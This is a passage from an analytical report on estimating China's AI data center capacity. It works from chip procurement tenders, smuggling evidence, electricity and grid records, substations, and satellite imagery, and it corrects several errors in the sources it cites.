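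Nvidia replied that asking for restricted chips online is not the same as building a working data center. It provides no support or repairs for restricted products in China, and it argued that a data center built from smuggled chips would be inefficient. Nvidia had an obvious interest in playing down the smuggling of its products, but its first point fairly describes what the documents can prove. An approval shows that a local government accepted a plan, and an applicant can easily list the best available chip in a plan.

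### What 24,000 petaflops means

Bloomberg also cited a government claim that Xinjiang had already built 24,000 PFLOPS of computing power, which cities such as Chongqing could use. Tom's Hardware equates this to around 12,000 H100s, which may be right but depends on a number format that its article doesn't state.

| If the 24,000 PFLOPS are in | One H100 supplies | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| FP8 with sparsity | 3.958 PFLOPS | about 6,100 |
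| FP8 without sparsity, or FP16 with it | 1.979 PFLOPS | about 12,100 |
| FP16 without sparsity | 0.990 PFLOPS | about 24,300 |

China's national total is in FP16, so the first row is unlikely. Choosing between the other two is harder. The answer is about 12,000 if Xinjiang's officials added up figures like the 1,979 in the Nanning tender, or about 24,000 if they used figures like Tsinghua's.

The comparison table in Tom's Hardware lists the H100's FP16 rate without sparsity as 495 TFLOPS, which is half the true figure. A reader who used that rate to estimate the number of chips would get more than 48,000.

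None of these results shows that Xinjiang has any H100s. The same total computing power could come from a larger number of slower chips, including Chinese ones. The 115,000 chips in the plans would provide roughly five to ten times the computing power the government claimed to have built.

Similar arithmetic can test whether a plan's figures are consistent with each other. NDTV's *Explained* (2025) carries a Reuters review of more than 100 tenders and academic papers. The review includes a June 2025 tender from a firm called Urumqi Jiangsuan for a 20,000-petaflop hub. Reuters lists the hub's equipment as more than 8,000 H200s, 12,000 Nvidia RTX 4090 gaming cards and 4,500 servers with Huawei's Ascend 910C.

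If each Huawei chip has 0.76 of the performance of an H100 and each server holds eight chips, the 4,500 Huawei servers alone would supply about 27,000 PFLOPS in FP16, more than the total for the whole hub. If the 4,500 were chips rather than servers, all the equipment together would supply about 15,000 PFLOPS without sparsity, which is closer to the hub's total. Either the tender counts in an unusual way or somebody confused chips with servers, a mistake that would change the number of Huawei chips by a factor of eight.

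### Did the chips arrive?

Reuters found good evidence that some H200s had reached China through the grey market by December 2025. A professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertised that his laboratory owned eight. Researchers from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and three universities reported in a paper that they had trained a model on four. Both claims are stronger evidence than a tender because they describe chips that someone already had or used, but each concerns a single server.

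The larger numbers in the review were for servers that buyers still only hoped to buy. A firm owned by the government of Binhai county, in Jiangsu province, wanted 48 servers with a total of 384 H200s by the end of 2025. In northern Xinjiang, a project in Burqin county planned 1,000 servers with Chinese chips and 100 with H100s or H200s. The project was unveiled in October 2024, in the same quarter that local governments approved the 39 projects.

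The rules have changed since Bloomberg's investigation. In December 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* lists Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance among ten approved firms, though Nvidia had not delivered any chips by then. According to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, the Chinese government let a few important developers buy the chip but limited imports.

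Later in 2026, H200s reached Chinese buyers, but The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China* raises the possibility that they went to Hong Kong. Engineers on the mainland can use chips in Hong Kong over a network link. An H200 purchase by a Chinese company is therefore no longer a sign of smuggling, and it doesn't show that the chip is on the mainland.

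None of this confirms the plan for Yiwu. The legal sales were for large technology companies, and the documented grey-market chips were mostly in universities. In May 2026, about a year and a half after the approvals, *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026) still said that Chinese firms planned to install the 115,000 chips.

### Searching 420,000 projects

*Hardwired Repression* (C4ADS, 2026) is one of the largest searches of Chinese project records. Its publisher, C4ADS, is an American nonprofit that uses public data to investigate conflict and security issues. Kondi started with about 420,000 projects approved by the authorities in Xinjiang, which the study calls the Uyghur region, and by the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps (XPCC), a paramilitary organization that runs cities, farms and companies there. Kondi then picked out the projects that mention 数据中心 ("data center") and traced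 the companies that build, operate and maintain them.

The study aimed to examine surveillance rather than measure computing capacity. In one case, a vocational school in Yanqi county signed a contract worth 796,900 yuan for a system that tracks students' meals, movements and curfews. The system included 15 facial recognition terminals and ten desktop computers with Nvidia gaming cards. This is important evidence about surveillance. However, a search for the words "data center" finds contracts like this one as well as those for AI data centers, and a school with ten desktop computers is not an AI data center in the sense used here.

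In the other case study, which is more relevant to location, Kondi found that China Telecom operates at least four data centers in Xinjiang, in Aksu, Urumqi, Hami and Korla. Its Xinjiang subsidiary also holds contracts with the XPCC, including a four-year one to build and maintain a facility for a statistics bureau's servers. The most expensive contract, for a medical insurance platform, is worth about 7.6 million yuan. That would buy only two or three AI servers at the prices in the Nanning tender, so the contracts are better evidence of who China Telecom's customers are than of any large cluster.

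Kondi warns against extrapolating from the two cases and notes that China restricts the information available. The chips that Kondi identified in the documents were all below the threshold for export controls, although Bloomberg had found plans for more than 115,000 restricted chips in the same region and Qinghai. Kondi cites Bloomberg's result but doesn't explain the difference. The search term may be part of the reason. Many AI projects use the name 智算中心, "intelligent computing center", and the search would miss records that use only this name.

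A second C4ADS study, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, did find restricted chips in procurement contracts from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026. Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 of these American-designed chips for about 11.9 million yuan. The buyers were in cities across the country, including Beijing, Shanghai, Xiamen and Kunming.

The study's 56 chips would fill only seven ordinary AI servers, so the study can't show how many restricted chips China has. It is more useful for showing how the purchases work. The chips were often a few items in a large order of products from many vendors, and the sellers were often regional resellers with no established license to sell Nvidia products. For example, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology bought four A100s as part of a communications management platform, under a contract that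 an analyst reading only titles would have no reason to open.

Some of the study's examples are not completed purchases. For example, no supplier had yet won Shanghai Maritime University's tender for two A800s and ten RTX 4090s.

The average price in the C4ADS study, about 213,000 yuan per chip, gives a rough check on the budgets of larger projects. At that price, the eight chips in a typical server would cost about 1.7 million yuan. Reuters found a filing from Xiaogan Yunqi Data Technology, in Hubei province, for a 307 million yuan project with 128 H200 servers, or 2.4 million yuan per server. That budget looks realistic because the H200 is newer than some of the chips in the study and the budget must cover more than chips. A much lower budget per server would be suspicious.

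### From the purchase to the building

Even a realistic tender can fail. Under the rules for the Nanning purchase, the procurement center can't open the bids if there are fewer than three bidders, and a bid that misses a single mandatory requirement, such as the GPU specification, is invalid. A buyer that asks for a scarce chip may therefore have to change the specification and start again. A database that treats the two tenders as separate purchases would then count two servers when the university wanted one. Matching tenders by buyer, quantity and budget is a safer way to find duplicates than relying on the project number, which may change when the buyer reissues the tender.

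When a tender gives no delivery address, the buyer's address works fairly well as a substitute for a university with one server, but poorly for a company that may have an office in one city and racks in another. A project can also involve several companies, as in the Xiaogan filing, under which Xiaogan Yunqi was to deploy the 128 servers for China Unicom, a state telecom operator, by March 2026. Xiaogan Yunqi may be the chip owner and China Unicom the operator, or China Unicom may be only the first customer and rent the computing to somebody else. The building could belong to either of them or to a third firm.

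Resellers make it harder to trace chips back to the manufacturer. TechSpot's *Resellers are enabling China to access Nvidia AI chips* reports that Reuters reviewed hundreds of tender documents in 2024 and identified ten Chinese entities that had obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers made by Supermicro, Dell and Gigabyte. Once a server is sold, the chip maker has no record of its final user. A reseller's name on an award notice is also a weak clue to a data center's location, because the same reseller may supply many unrelated sites.

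When a buyer rents computing power, the procurement record doesn't show the hardware. In December 2025, Beihang University's School of Cyberspace Security sought a supplier to rent it "H200-level" computing power. The university didn't need to know where the chips were, and renting would let it use restricted hardware without importing any.

Guangxi Information Center's *广西壮族自治区信息中心智能算力服务采购* (2026) does the same on a larger scale. The first lot has a budget of 41.94 million yuan and requires at least 354 PFLOPS in FP16 for the regional government's cloud. If that figure excludes sparsity, it equals about 360 H100s, or 45 servers. The supplier might install new machines or rent out ones already recorded in another tender, so adding the 354 PFLOPS to a list of hardware purchases could count the same chips twice.

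## Electricity records and environmental filings

A large AI data center uses enough electricity to appear in the files of energy regulators, grid companies and sometimes environmental bureaus. Its power supply also limits how many chips it can run. Five kinds of Chinese record may contain a useful power figure.

| Record | Figure it may contain | What the figure describes |
|---|---|---|
| Energy-conservation review decision | Annual energy use | One project's planned use |
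| Environmental assessment | Backup generators, cooling equipment | Planned equipment |
| Substation approval | Voltage and transformer capacity | The most the substation can deliver, perhaps to many customers |
| Approval of a wind or solar project that supplies a data center | Generating capacity, expected output | Part of the data center's supply |
| Regional electricity statistics | Kilowatt-hours used | Actual use across a city, province or country |

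Only the regional statistics measure past electricity use. Among the other records, a review decision is probably the best because it concerns a single named project. An environmental assessment often covers only a substation, as in Datong, and then need not list the generators or cooling equipment next door.

### From kilowatt-hours to megawatts

Suppose a review decision allows a data center to use 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average draw is 114 MW. This is power for the whole facility, and dividing it by a PUE of 1.25 leaves 91 MW for the computing equipment. If average use is 70% of capacity, the data center has about 130 MW of IT capacity:

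IT capacity = annual electricity ÷ 8,760 hours ÷ PUE ÷ average use

The last two inputs are usually guesses. Epoch AI cites an average PUE of 1.09 across Google's data centers in 2025, and an average of 1.44 from the Uptime Institute, an industry body, for data centers of at least 30 MW. Those two values and the 60–80% range for average use give the following IT capacities for the same 1 billion kilowatt-hours:

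| PUE | 60% average use | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 175 MW | 150 MW | 131 MW |
| 1.25 | 152 MW | 130 MW | 114 MW |
| 1.44 | 132 MW | 113 MW | 99 MW |

The two guesses affect the estimates about equally, and together they make the highest almost twice the lowest. But average use could be much lower in a half-empty Chinese data center. At 30%, the estimate in the middle row would be 304 MW.

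"Use" in this formula means the share of power capacity that the equipment draws. It differs from the 20–30% utilization rates that officials and analysts quote for Chinese computing centers, because chips that are switched on but idle still draw power and empty racks draw none. Putting those rates directly into the formula would make many sites look too large.

The PUE in the formula should be the average over the year rather than the higher peak value, since it divides a year's energy.

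An estimate based on actual annual consumption also understates a site's year-end size if the site grew during the year. A site that draws 50 MW until the end of June and 100 MW afterwards averages about 75 MW, a quarter less than it draws in December.

Review decisions may also state energy in tons of coal rather than kilowatt-hours, and there are two ways to convert. One counts only the energy in the electricity itself, about 0.123 kg of coal per kilowatt-hour. The other counts the coal a power station would burn to produce it, roughly 0.3 kg. A decision for 100,000 tons therefore means an average draw of about 93 MW by the first method and 38 MW by the second, a larger difference than any reasonable error in PUE would cause.

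### What Ulanqab's electricity reveals

Approvals for "direct green power connections" (绿电直连) have become more common as Beijing tries to match data centers with renewable power. In these projects, a dedicated line carries electricity from a nearby wind or solar farm to the customer. China Youth Daily's *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？* (2026), an article prompted by a government press conference, reports that the country's first such project at a data center began operating in Ulanqab in July 2025. The project has 300 MW of wind and solar capacity and 45 MW of storage, and should supply more than 800 million kilowatt-hours a year for its own use.

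The 300 MW is the farm's full output, which wind and solar farms produce only part of the time, so it doesn't measure the size of the data center. The 800 million kilowatt-hours a year averages 91 MW. With a PUE of 1.25 and 70% average use, that would supply about 104 MW of IT capacity. The data center may well be larger, because it can also buy from the grid. It could also be smaller for now if the farm was built for a load that hasn't fully arrived, since the 800 million is an expected output. The article doesn't name the data center, so the next step would be to search for the approval using the Chinese term and the city's name.

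These approvals cover few sites so far. Xinhua's *从三个“新”看前三季度全国能源形势* (2026) reports that 24 provinces had issued rules for direct connections by the end of September 2026, but that China had approved only 12 for computing facilities. China Youth Daily gives the same national figure, but also reports 14 approved direct connections in Ulanqab alone. Some of Ulanqab's 14 presumably supply other industries, or the city counts differently. Either way, the number of approvals would be a poor estimate of the number of data centers.

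The city's total consumption is more informative. Ulanqab's internet data services averaged 920 MW in the first half of 2026, which the formula converts to roughly 1.05 GW of IT capacity, or between 0.8 and 1.4 GW across the values in the table. One Chinese commentary gave a fairly close figure of 1.2 GW for the city in 2025. VNET's Bayin campus, at an estimated 221 MW, would be about a fifth of the city's total.

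Electricity use also implies that nearly all the racks in Ulanqab's signed projects are still only planned. China Youth Daily reported that by October 2026 the city had signed 109 computing center projects with more than 7 million racks. If all those racks existed, 920 MW would give each one about 130 watts, less than many single servers use.

Grid companies sometimes publish similar figures for a province. State Grid's Zhejiang subsidiary disclosed that the province's computing centers used 1.529 billion kilowatt-hours in the first quarter, according to *Zhejiang's Q1 2026 Computing Center Electricity Consumption Surges 26.43% YoY* (2026), a notice from the metals information service SMM. This is an average of about 708 MW, or about 810 MW of IT capacity under the middle assumptions. Hangzhou and Jiaxing led demand, which narrows the search to two cities but doesn't identify individual sites.

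Grid companies occasionally reveal how much power a group of data centers was using at a particular moment. During an evening peak in August 2026, State Grid asked computing centers in northern Hebei to reduce their demand. China Youth Daily reports that 11 centers freed more than 100 MW in under ten minutes. They must have been drawing at least that much beforehand, or about 9 MW each on average. The true figure was probably much higher, since few operators would shut down completely. This is good evidence that the 11 centers were running, though the article doesn't identify them.

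### The national total

Internet data services across China used 22.9 billion kilowatt-hours in the first quarter of 2026, 44% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's power use up 5.2% in Q1* (2026). That is an average draw of about 10.6 GW over the quarter's 2,160 hours. The figure comes from the National Energy Administration, the government's energy agency. Huanqiu's *中电联:预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过4亿千瓦* (2026), which covers the quarterly report from the China Electricity Council, an industry association, gives the same total as Xinhua for all electricity use but no separate figure for data centers.

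The National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026) reports that internet data services used 9.9 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in October, an average of 13.3 GW. They used 89.2 billion kilowatt-hours in the first ten months of the year, up 40.8% from the same period a year earlier. Growth in October was slower, at 34.7%, a figure that Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026) also reports.

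Translation can introduce large errors into these figures. Chinese statistics count in units of 亿, or 100 million, so the first-quarter figure appears as 229亿 (22.9 billion) kilowatt-hours. GMT8 Press's English version gave it as 0.229 billion, which is a hundred times too small. Converting to megawatts makes the mistake obvious, because 0.229 billion kilowatt-hours in a quarter is an average of 106 MW, less than Huawei's Horinger campus alone could draw. The unit 万千瓦, or 10 MW, can cause similar errors in power figures.

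A more serious problem is that "internet data services" doesn't cover all data centers. The administration's growth rates imply that this category used about 63 billion kilowatt-hours in the first ten months of 2025, or about 78 billion for the full year if use stayed at October's level. China Youth Daily reports that the country's computing centers used 170 billion that year, more than twice as much. The most likely explanation is that the smaller total is based on each customer's industry, so a data center that belongs to a bank or a telecom operator may be counted under its owner's business.

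Growth rates for the two kinds of total can also differ. Xinhua's *财经聚焦丨从前三季度用电量看经济发展新动能* (2026) cites figures from China Southern Grid, which serves five southern provinces including Guangdong and Guizhou. Its sales to internet data services rose 55.1% in the first three quarters of 2026, but consumption at the several hundred data centers it monitors rose only 26.8%. New sites may not be on the monitored list yet, or some existing customers may have moved into the internet data services category. Without an explanation for the gap, neither rate is a reliable measure of data center growth in the south.

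The broad total sets an upper limit on AI capacity but doesn't show AI's share of it. Spread over 2025, 170 billion kilowatt-hours is an average of 19.4 GW, which implies about 22 GW of IT capacity at a PUE of 1.25 and 70% use. This is close to the 24 GW or more that Everlyn and colleagues, using different evidence, estimate China has built. The narrower category doesn't set an upper limit, since some AI data centers may be outside it.

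Official computing figures suggest that AI's electricity use is well below the ceiling. China Youth Daily reports that China had 2,592 EFLOPS of AI computing capacity at the end of September 2026, up 146% in a year. Electricity use by internet data services grew by only about 40% over a similar period. If AI already accounted for most of that electricity, this gap would mean that the new chips were far more efficient than the old ones or were sitting idle.

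A rough estimate puts AI's share of the 22 GW at a quarter. If the 2,592 EFLOPS are in FP16 without sparsity, they equal about 2.6 million H100s. Huawei's Horinger campus has about 2.1 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, and at that rate the national total would need 5.5 GW. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the number format is uncertain and one Huawei campus may not represent the country. Still, treating all of China's data center electricity as AI would probably overstate AI capacity several times over.

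The National Energy Administration expects computing to use 800 billion kilowatt-hours in 2030, an average of 91 GW. That is 4.7 times the 170 billion used in 2025. Mistakenly comparing the forecast with the narrower figure of 78 billion would make it look like a tenfold increase.

### Substations

A substation lowers the voltage of power from the grid so that customers can use it. Its capacity shows a data center's maximum draw only if it serves that site alone. At Gui'an, the main data center district in Guizhou, a 500 kV substation is said to add 4 GW of supply. That is nearly a third of what all of China's internet data services drew on average in October 2026, too much to plausibly be for a single data center. Substations at this voltage feed many smaller ones, which may also supply factories and homes, and grid companies size them for years of expected growth. The 4 GW is best read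 as a sign of how much demand planners expect in the district.

A smaller substation on the data center's own land is much better evidence, but its approval can still lead to an overestimate of the site's load. Engineers often install a spare transformer so that the site keeps running when one fails. Two 100 MW transformers may therefore support a load of only 100 MW, and adding their capacities would give twice the true figure.

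The best-documented test of substation evidence comes from Memphis, Tennessee, where the AI company xAI runs a data center called Colossus. The Federation of American Scientists identified three substations there in overhead images. The local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water, had labeled two of them on a satellite photograph in July 2024, as an existing 8 MW substation and a planned 150 MW one. The third had no published label but looked about the same size as the 150 MW substation, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

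The utility later announced, in May 2025, that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the new one. xAI had asked for another 150 MW, and the utility was building a third substation to provide it. The estimate for the third substation therefore matched the planned supply, while the second substation was delivering about 5% less than its label.

This result is encouraging, but the case was easy. The utility had published the capacity of a similar substation next door, built for the same customer, and its announcement about the third came before the October 2025 image that the Federation of American Scientists used. The comparison shows that the method gives a consistent answer, but not that it can predict an unknown one. Chinese sites will often lack a nearby substation with a published capacity, and many Chinese substations are inside buildings, which makes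 their equipment harder to compare.

Grid capacity also leaves out electricity that a site generates itself. Colossus had gas turbines as well as a grid connection, so an estimate based only on its substations would have been too low. Counting only power from the public grid would similarly miss electricity from the wind and solar project in Ulanqab.

### Generators and outdated filings

Backup generators can indicate a data center's size because operators often buy enough of them to carry the peak load if the grid fails. An environmental assessment that listed forty generators of 2.5 MW each, for example, would suggest a facility of up to 100 MW. But the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak load, according to Epoch AI, so a generator count is most likely to underestimate the size of these sites.

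Filings can also become outdated. In January 2025 Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, and a permit for the full plan would not have shown the delay. Companies can build more than they filed for, too. In Memphis, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs taken by April 2025 showed 35. After public complaints it began removing the extra ones, and 12 were visible in October.

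The two-year limit on Chinese energy approvals filters out projects that never start, but not those that start and then shrink or stop halfway. For these, the record of the pre-operation inspection, if a researcher can find it, should be a better guide to what the company built than the original approval.

### What the electricity is for

Even with a perfect power figure, an analyst can't tell how much electricity goes to AI, because many Chinese campuses combine AI servers with storage and ordinary cloud services. For example, an electricity bill for Huawei's entire Horinger campus would include the north zone, which probably holds no powerful AI chips. Converting the whole bill into H100-equivalents would therefore overstate the campus's AI computing capacity.

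Cryptocurrency mines can be mistaken for data centers in older records. Before China banned mining in 2021, miners used large amounts of cheap electricity in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and elsewhere, in buildings that, like data centers, had rows of computers, heavy cooling and their own substations. A large power connection approved in 2019 or 2020 may have served a mine, even if a data center company now owns the site. The ban also makes long-run comparisons difficult, because where officials counted mining as a data service, the end of mining would have hidden some of the growth in data centers.

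## Satellite photographs: finding a site and dating its construction

Satellite photographs show what is on a particular plot and roughly when it was built, whether or not the company has announced it. Electricity records can suggest how much power a data center uses but rarely show which buildings use it.

### What each kind of image shows

The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most land about every five days at a resolution of 10 meters, meaning each pixel covers ground 10 meters wide. Anyone can download the images free. The best commercial images have a resolution of 30 to 50 centimeters. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent sharp image typically costs hundreds to several thousand dollars.

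A building of 100 by 200 meters covers 200 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image, where each pixel is 10 meters wide. That is enough to see its outline and the change from bare soil to a pale roof, but not the equipment around it. The cooling towers at Google's Omaha building have fans 5.5 meters across. Each fan would be about half a pixel wide in a Sentinel-2 image, 11 pixels wide at a resolution of 50 centimeters and 18 at 30 centimeters. Air-cooled chillers, the boxy units that cool many data centers without evaporating water, have fans that are often less than a meter across. The Federation of American Scientists finds that these fans are generally distinct only in images sharper than 30 centimeters.

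| Image | Cost | What it shows | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | Free | Cleared land, large buildings, new roofs | Too coarse for equipment |
| Google Earth | Free | Often cooling units and generators | The analyst can't choose the date |
| Commercial archive | Paid | Cooling units, generators, cranes, cars | There may be no image from the right month |
| New commercial image, taken to order | Paid | The same, close to a chosen date | Clouds can hide the site |

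Epoch AI uses all four. It buys through SkyWatch, a marketplace that sells archive images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus and takes orders for new ones.

Sharp satellite images are too expensive to use for searching large areas. One set covering all of Ulanqab prefecture would cost more than $600,000, even at $15 per square kilometer. Researchers therefore search with free images and buy sharp ones only for the few square kilometers around a promising site.

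### From a county to a building

A search usually begins with a place name in a document or news story. After the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI searched a large part of the county on Google Earth and noticed a big patch of freshly cleared land. Zooming in, it found buildings that could be data centers, and they matched an Amazon data center it had already identified in Indiana.

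This last step works because large companies tend to reuse their designs. An analyst who knows what one of a company's buildings looks like can often recognize the next, but when a company builds its first site in a region, there is no earlier building there to compare it with.

Analysts can start their search with China's national computing hubs. Sinocities zoomed in on several of the clusters named in national policy, looking at the data center districts and the substations, wind farms and solar arrays that supply them. In Zhangjiakou, for instance, the search narrows to two counties, Zhangbei in the north and Huailai near the border with Beijing.

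Knowing the district is rarely enough to identify the owner. China Telecom, China Mobile and Huawei have data centers near one another in Horinger New Area, and several national banks have planned data centers there. Land clearing is also harder to interpret than in Mississippi because the land may not have been empty. Cottier and Bye report that satellite images of Horinger show villages demolished to make way for data centers. A demolished village suggests a large project, but the project could equally be a factory or new housing.

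### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, data centers and warehouses both look like large buildings with flat, often pale roofs. Epoch AI uses a combination of three features to tell them apart.

| Feature | Usual appearance from above | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment | Rectangular units with fans on top, on the roof or beside the building | Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside |
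| Backup generators | Similar long boxes in a row beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks | An enclosure can hide them |
| Substation | A gray slab with transformers, metal frames and cables | It may be indoors, or serve a neighbor |

Other kinds of facilities can have any one of these features. A factory may have its own substation and cooling towers, for example, but it is much less likely to have a long row of identical generators as well. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a large building with only trucks and loading areas visible around its edges is probably a warehouse.

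The Federation's guide and Epoch AI's largely agree, but they aren't independent, because the Federation's author worked on Epoch AI's data center project and used information collected for it. Most of the patterns in the Federation's guide come from American sites, and its author warns that they are guidelines rather than strict rules.

Many substations in China are indoors, so an analyst looking for an open gray yard would miss them. Epoch AI recognizes them by the cables coming out of a plain rectangular building. The Federation suggests several reasons for indoor substations in general, including compact gas-insulated equipment, noise reduction and protection from a hot, dry climate. At Huawei's Horinger campus, the backup generators are enclosed too, so the cooling equipment on the roofs is the clearest of the three features.

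Cooling equipment also helps to distinguish AI buildings from ordinary ones. In an image of Horinger's north zone from 18 August 2026, Cottier and Bye saw three cooling towers and several small chillers at one building and no visible cooling equipment at another. The cooling units had not changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that more equipment was still to be installed.

A building's area is a much weaker clue than its equipment. In the design-studio project *Beijing-Zhangjiakou, CN*, Berka, John and Flores Soto (2026) estimated that the mapped campuses around Zhangjiakou have about 550,000 square meters of data center floor. They compared this with a Swiss data center that has 10,000 square meters, 80,000 servers and 40 MW of IT power. Scaling up by floor area gives 4.4 million servers, but provincial sources estimated only about 1.72 million in 2025.

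The project's power figure is much further off. Scaling the Swiss 40 MW by the same factor of 55 gives 2,200 MW, but Berka and colleagues report about 121,000 MW. That is exactly 55 times 2,200 MW, so they probably applied the factor twice. Their figure is also about six times the average power draw of all China's computing centers in 2025.

### When the map and the photograph disagree

An analyst who takes a data center's coordinates from a Chinese map and looks them up in a satellite image will often land on the wrong plot, because public maps in China are deliberately distorted. They must use an official coordinate system called GCJ-02, which shifts each point from its position in WGS-84, the worldwide system that GPS and most satellite images use. The shift varies by location and is usually between about 100 and 700 meters.

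Shifting a marker by 500 meters is enough to confuse neighboring sites. Sinnet's plot in Horinger covers about 71,500 square meters, so it would be about 270 meters on each side if it were square. The shift would put the marker on someone else's land, possibly on another data center.

Baidu, which runs one of China's main map services, adds its own shift to the official one. Baidu's shift moves a point by roughly 0.006 degrees in both latitude and longitude, or about 850 meters in a straight line in Inner Mongolia. A position copied from Baidu can therefore be more than a kilometer from the true one, depending on whether the two shifts add together or partly cancel out.

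The government has not published the official formula, but programmers have reproduced it closely, and free conversion tools are easy to find. Adding the shift is a direct calculation. To remove it, a program guesses the true position, applies the shift to the guess and measures how far the result is from the Chinese coordinates. It corrects the guess by that difference and repeats until the shifted guess matches the Chinese coordinates, which usually takes a few rounds.

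The more common mistake is choosing the wrong conversion. A document may list coordinates without identifying their system, and converting a position that was already in WGS-84 creates an error as large as the one the conversion was meant to remove. Analysts can check the result against a landmark, such as a road junction, that appears on both the satellite image and the Chinese map. The official shift varies by only a few meters across a single campus, so one good landmark is enough to align the whole site.

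An analyst can also locate a site without using coordinates, by finding it on a Chinese map service and then looking for the same roads and roofs in an ordinary satellite image. The Chinese service's streets and satellite layer line up because they share the same distortion. This method works well for a plot like Sinnet's, because the company's report names the road on each side.

Berka and colleagues ran into these problems when they mapped Zhangjiakou. Streets on Google's maps did not line up with the satellite images, almost certainly because the two layers used different coordinate systems, and Baidu's positions were often better. Some areas around data centers were also blurred on Google's services, but the students do not establish whether this was deliberate. Baidu sometimes offered little information about particular sites, and the students checked positions by hand across several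 platforms.

An area that is blurred on one service may be sharp in another supplier's image. Old images are a more common problem. Everlyn and colleagues report that Chinese builders routinely deliver 100 MW facilities in under 12 months, so a public map with a two-year-old image could show a field where a large data center is now running. Specialists face this problem too. When Epoch AI updated *Alibaba Zhangbei* in July 2026, the latest satellite image of that campus was almost seven months old.

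News photographs can fill some of these gaps at no cost. People's Daily Online carries a Xinhua drone photograph of a VNET data center in Ulanqab, taken on 10 September 2026. Epoch AI's latest sharp satellite image of VNET's Bayin campus is from 6 May, four months earlier. The photograph's caption doesn't name the campus, so an analyst would first have to match the buildings to those in the satellite image. Drone photographs can also show the sides of buildings, which are hard to see from directly above.

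### VNET's Ulanqab campus, date by date

Analysts took some of the dates in Epoch AI's timeline for the Bayin campus from images and calculated the rest. Epoch AI publishes the images with the buildings, substations, backup power and cooling marked, so other people can check the identifications.

| Date | Event in Epoch AI's timeline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2024 | Land clearing begins for buildings 1 and 2 | Seen |
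| 5 February 2025 | Buildings 1–5 under construction, with chillers in place but no complete roof | Seen |
| April 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete | Seen |
| 1 July 2025 | Building 1 operating | April plus three months |
| 1 August 2025 | Nine buildings started; buildings 2 and 5 structurally complete | Seen |
| September 2025 | Building 4 structurally complete | Seen |
| 1 November 2025 | Buildings 2 and 5 operating | August plus three months |
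| 1 December 2025 | Building 4 operating | September plus three months |
| 6 May 2026 | Building 9 has all its chillers but no finished roof | Seen |
| End of 2026 | Building 9 operating | Projected from earlier buildings |
| Late 2027 or early 2028 | All nine buildings operating | Projected |

All the operating dates for 2025 depend on the three months Epoch AI allows for fitting out a building with servers, and they are less precise than they look. If building 1 was finished at the end of April rather than the beginning, the same calculation would give the end of July instead of 1 July.

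A longer fit-out would make a much bigger difference. Epoch AI attributes 38 MW of the campus's 221 MW of IT power to building 1. If fitting out took six months, only building 1 would have been running on 1 December 2025, and the campus would have had 38 MW in operation instead of 221 MW. By the end of March 2026, both assumptions would give 221 MW. The assumed fit-out time therefore affects estimates of capacity on a given date much more than estimates of the campus's eventual size.

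In its entry for 5 March 2026, Epoch AI describes the four buildings in a satellite image as operating, but it doesn't mention any direct sign of operation, such as moving fans. The description may be based on the calculated dates rather than the image.

Neighboring buildings do not always progress at the same pace. In August 2025, builders had started the final roofs of both buildings 3 and 4. Building 4 was complete by September, but the entries for March and May 2026 still do not list building 3 as operating. Epoch AI gives no reason for the difference.

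VNET's campus also departs from the usual order of construction. The Federation of American Scientists lists the stages as clearing the site, planning the hall, laying foundations, putting up the steel frame, roofing, cladding, installing cooling and power equipment, and commissioning. At VNET's campus, chillers were in place before any roof was complete, so an analyst who relied on the listed order would think the buildings were closer to completion than they were.

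Forecasts for the remaining buildings depend on which earlier ones the analyst uses for comparison. Epoch AI writes that the eastern buildings took roughly a year each from clearing to operation, but its dates imply about 15 months for building 1 and 19 for building 2. It expects the western buildings, 6 to 9, to take about two years because workers cleared that land in late 2024 and none of the four was structurally complete by mid-2026. At that pace, building 9 would be running around now, as Epoch AI projected, but the other three would have little time to finish on the same schedule. The later date for the whole nine-building section allows for this.

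### Testing the three-month assumption

Huawei's Horinger campus offers a rough test, because Epoch AI has seven sharp images of it and could judge from signs such as moving fans whether three of the buildings were running.

| Building | State of the exterior | First image judged to show it running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete on 24 February 2025 | 11 June 2025 |
| 4 | Complete on 24 February 2025 except for several cooling towers | 12 May 2026 |
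| 5 | Almost complete on 12 May 2026 | 18 August 2026 |

Building 5 gives the best evidence. It was still unfinished on 12 May and was running 98 days later, so it took at most a little over three months to start running after completion. Building 1 also fits the assumption, but less conclusively. Its two images are 107 days apart, and it could have been finished well before the first or started running well before the second.

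Building 4 took much longer. By June 2025, workers had mostly finished the paving and landscaping around it, but some of its cooling towers were missing. The missing towers were in place by 5 March 2026, when a crane still stood over the building. Epoch AI did not judge it to be operating until May, whereas allowing three months from June 2025 would have predicted a start by September. Three months therefore seems a reasonable estimate once the cooling equipment is complete, but not when the building only looks finished. Sentinel-2 images are too coarse to show whether the cooling equipment is all there.

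### Can images find a site that nobody has mentioned?

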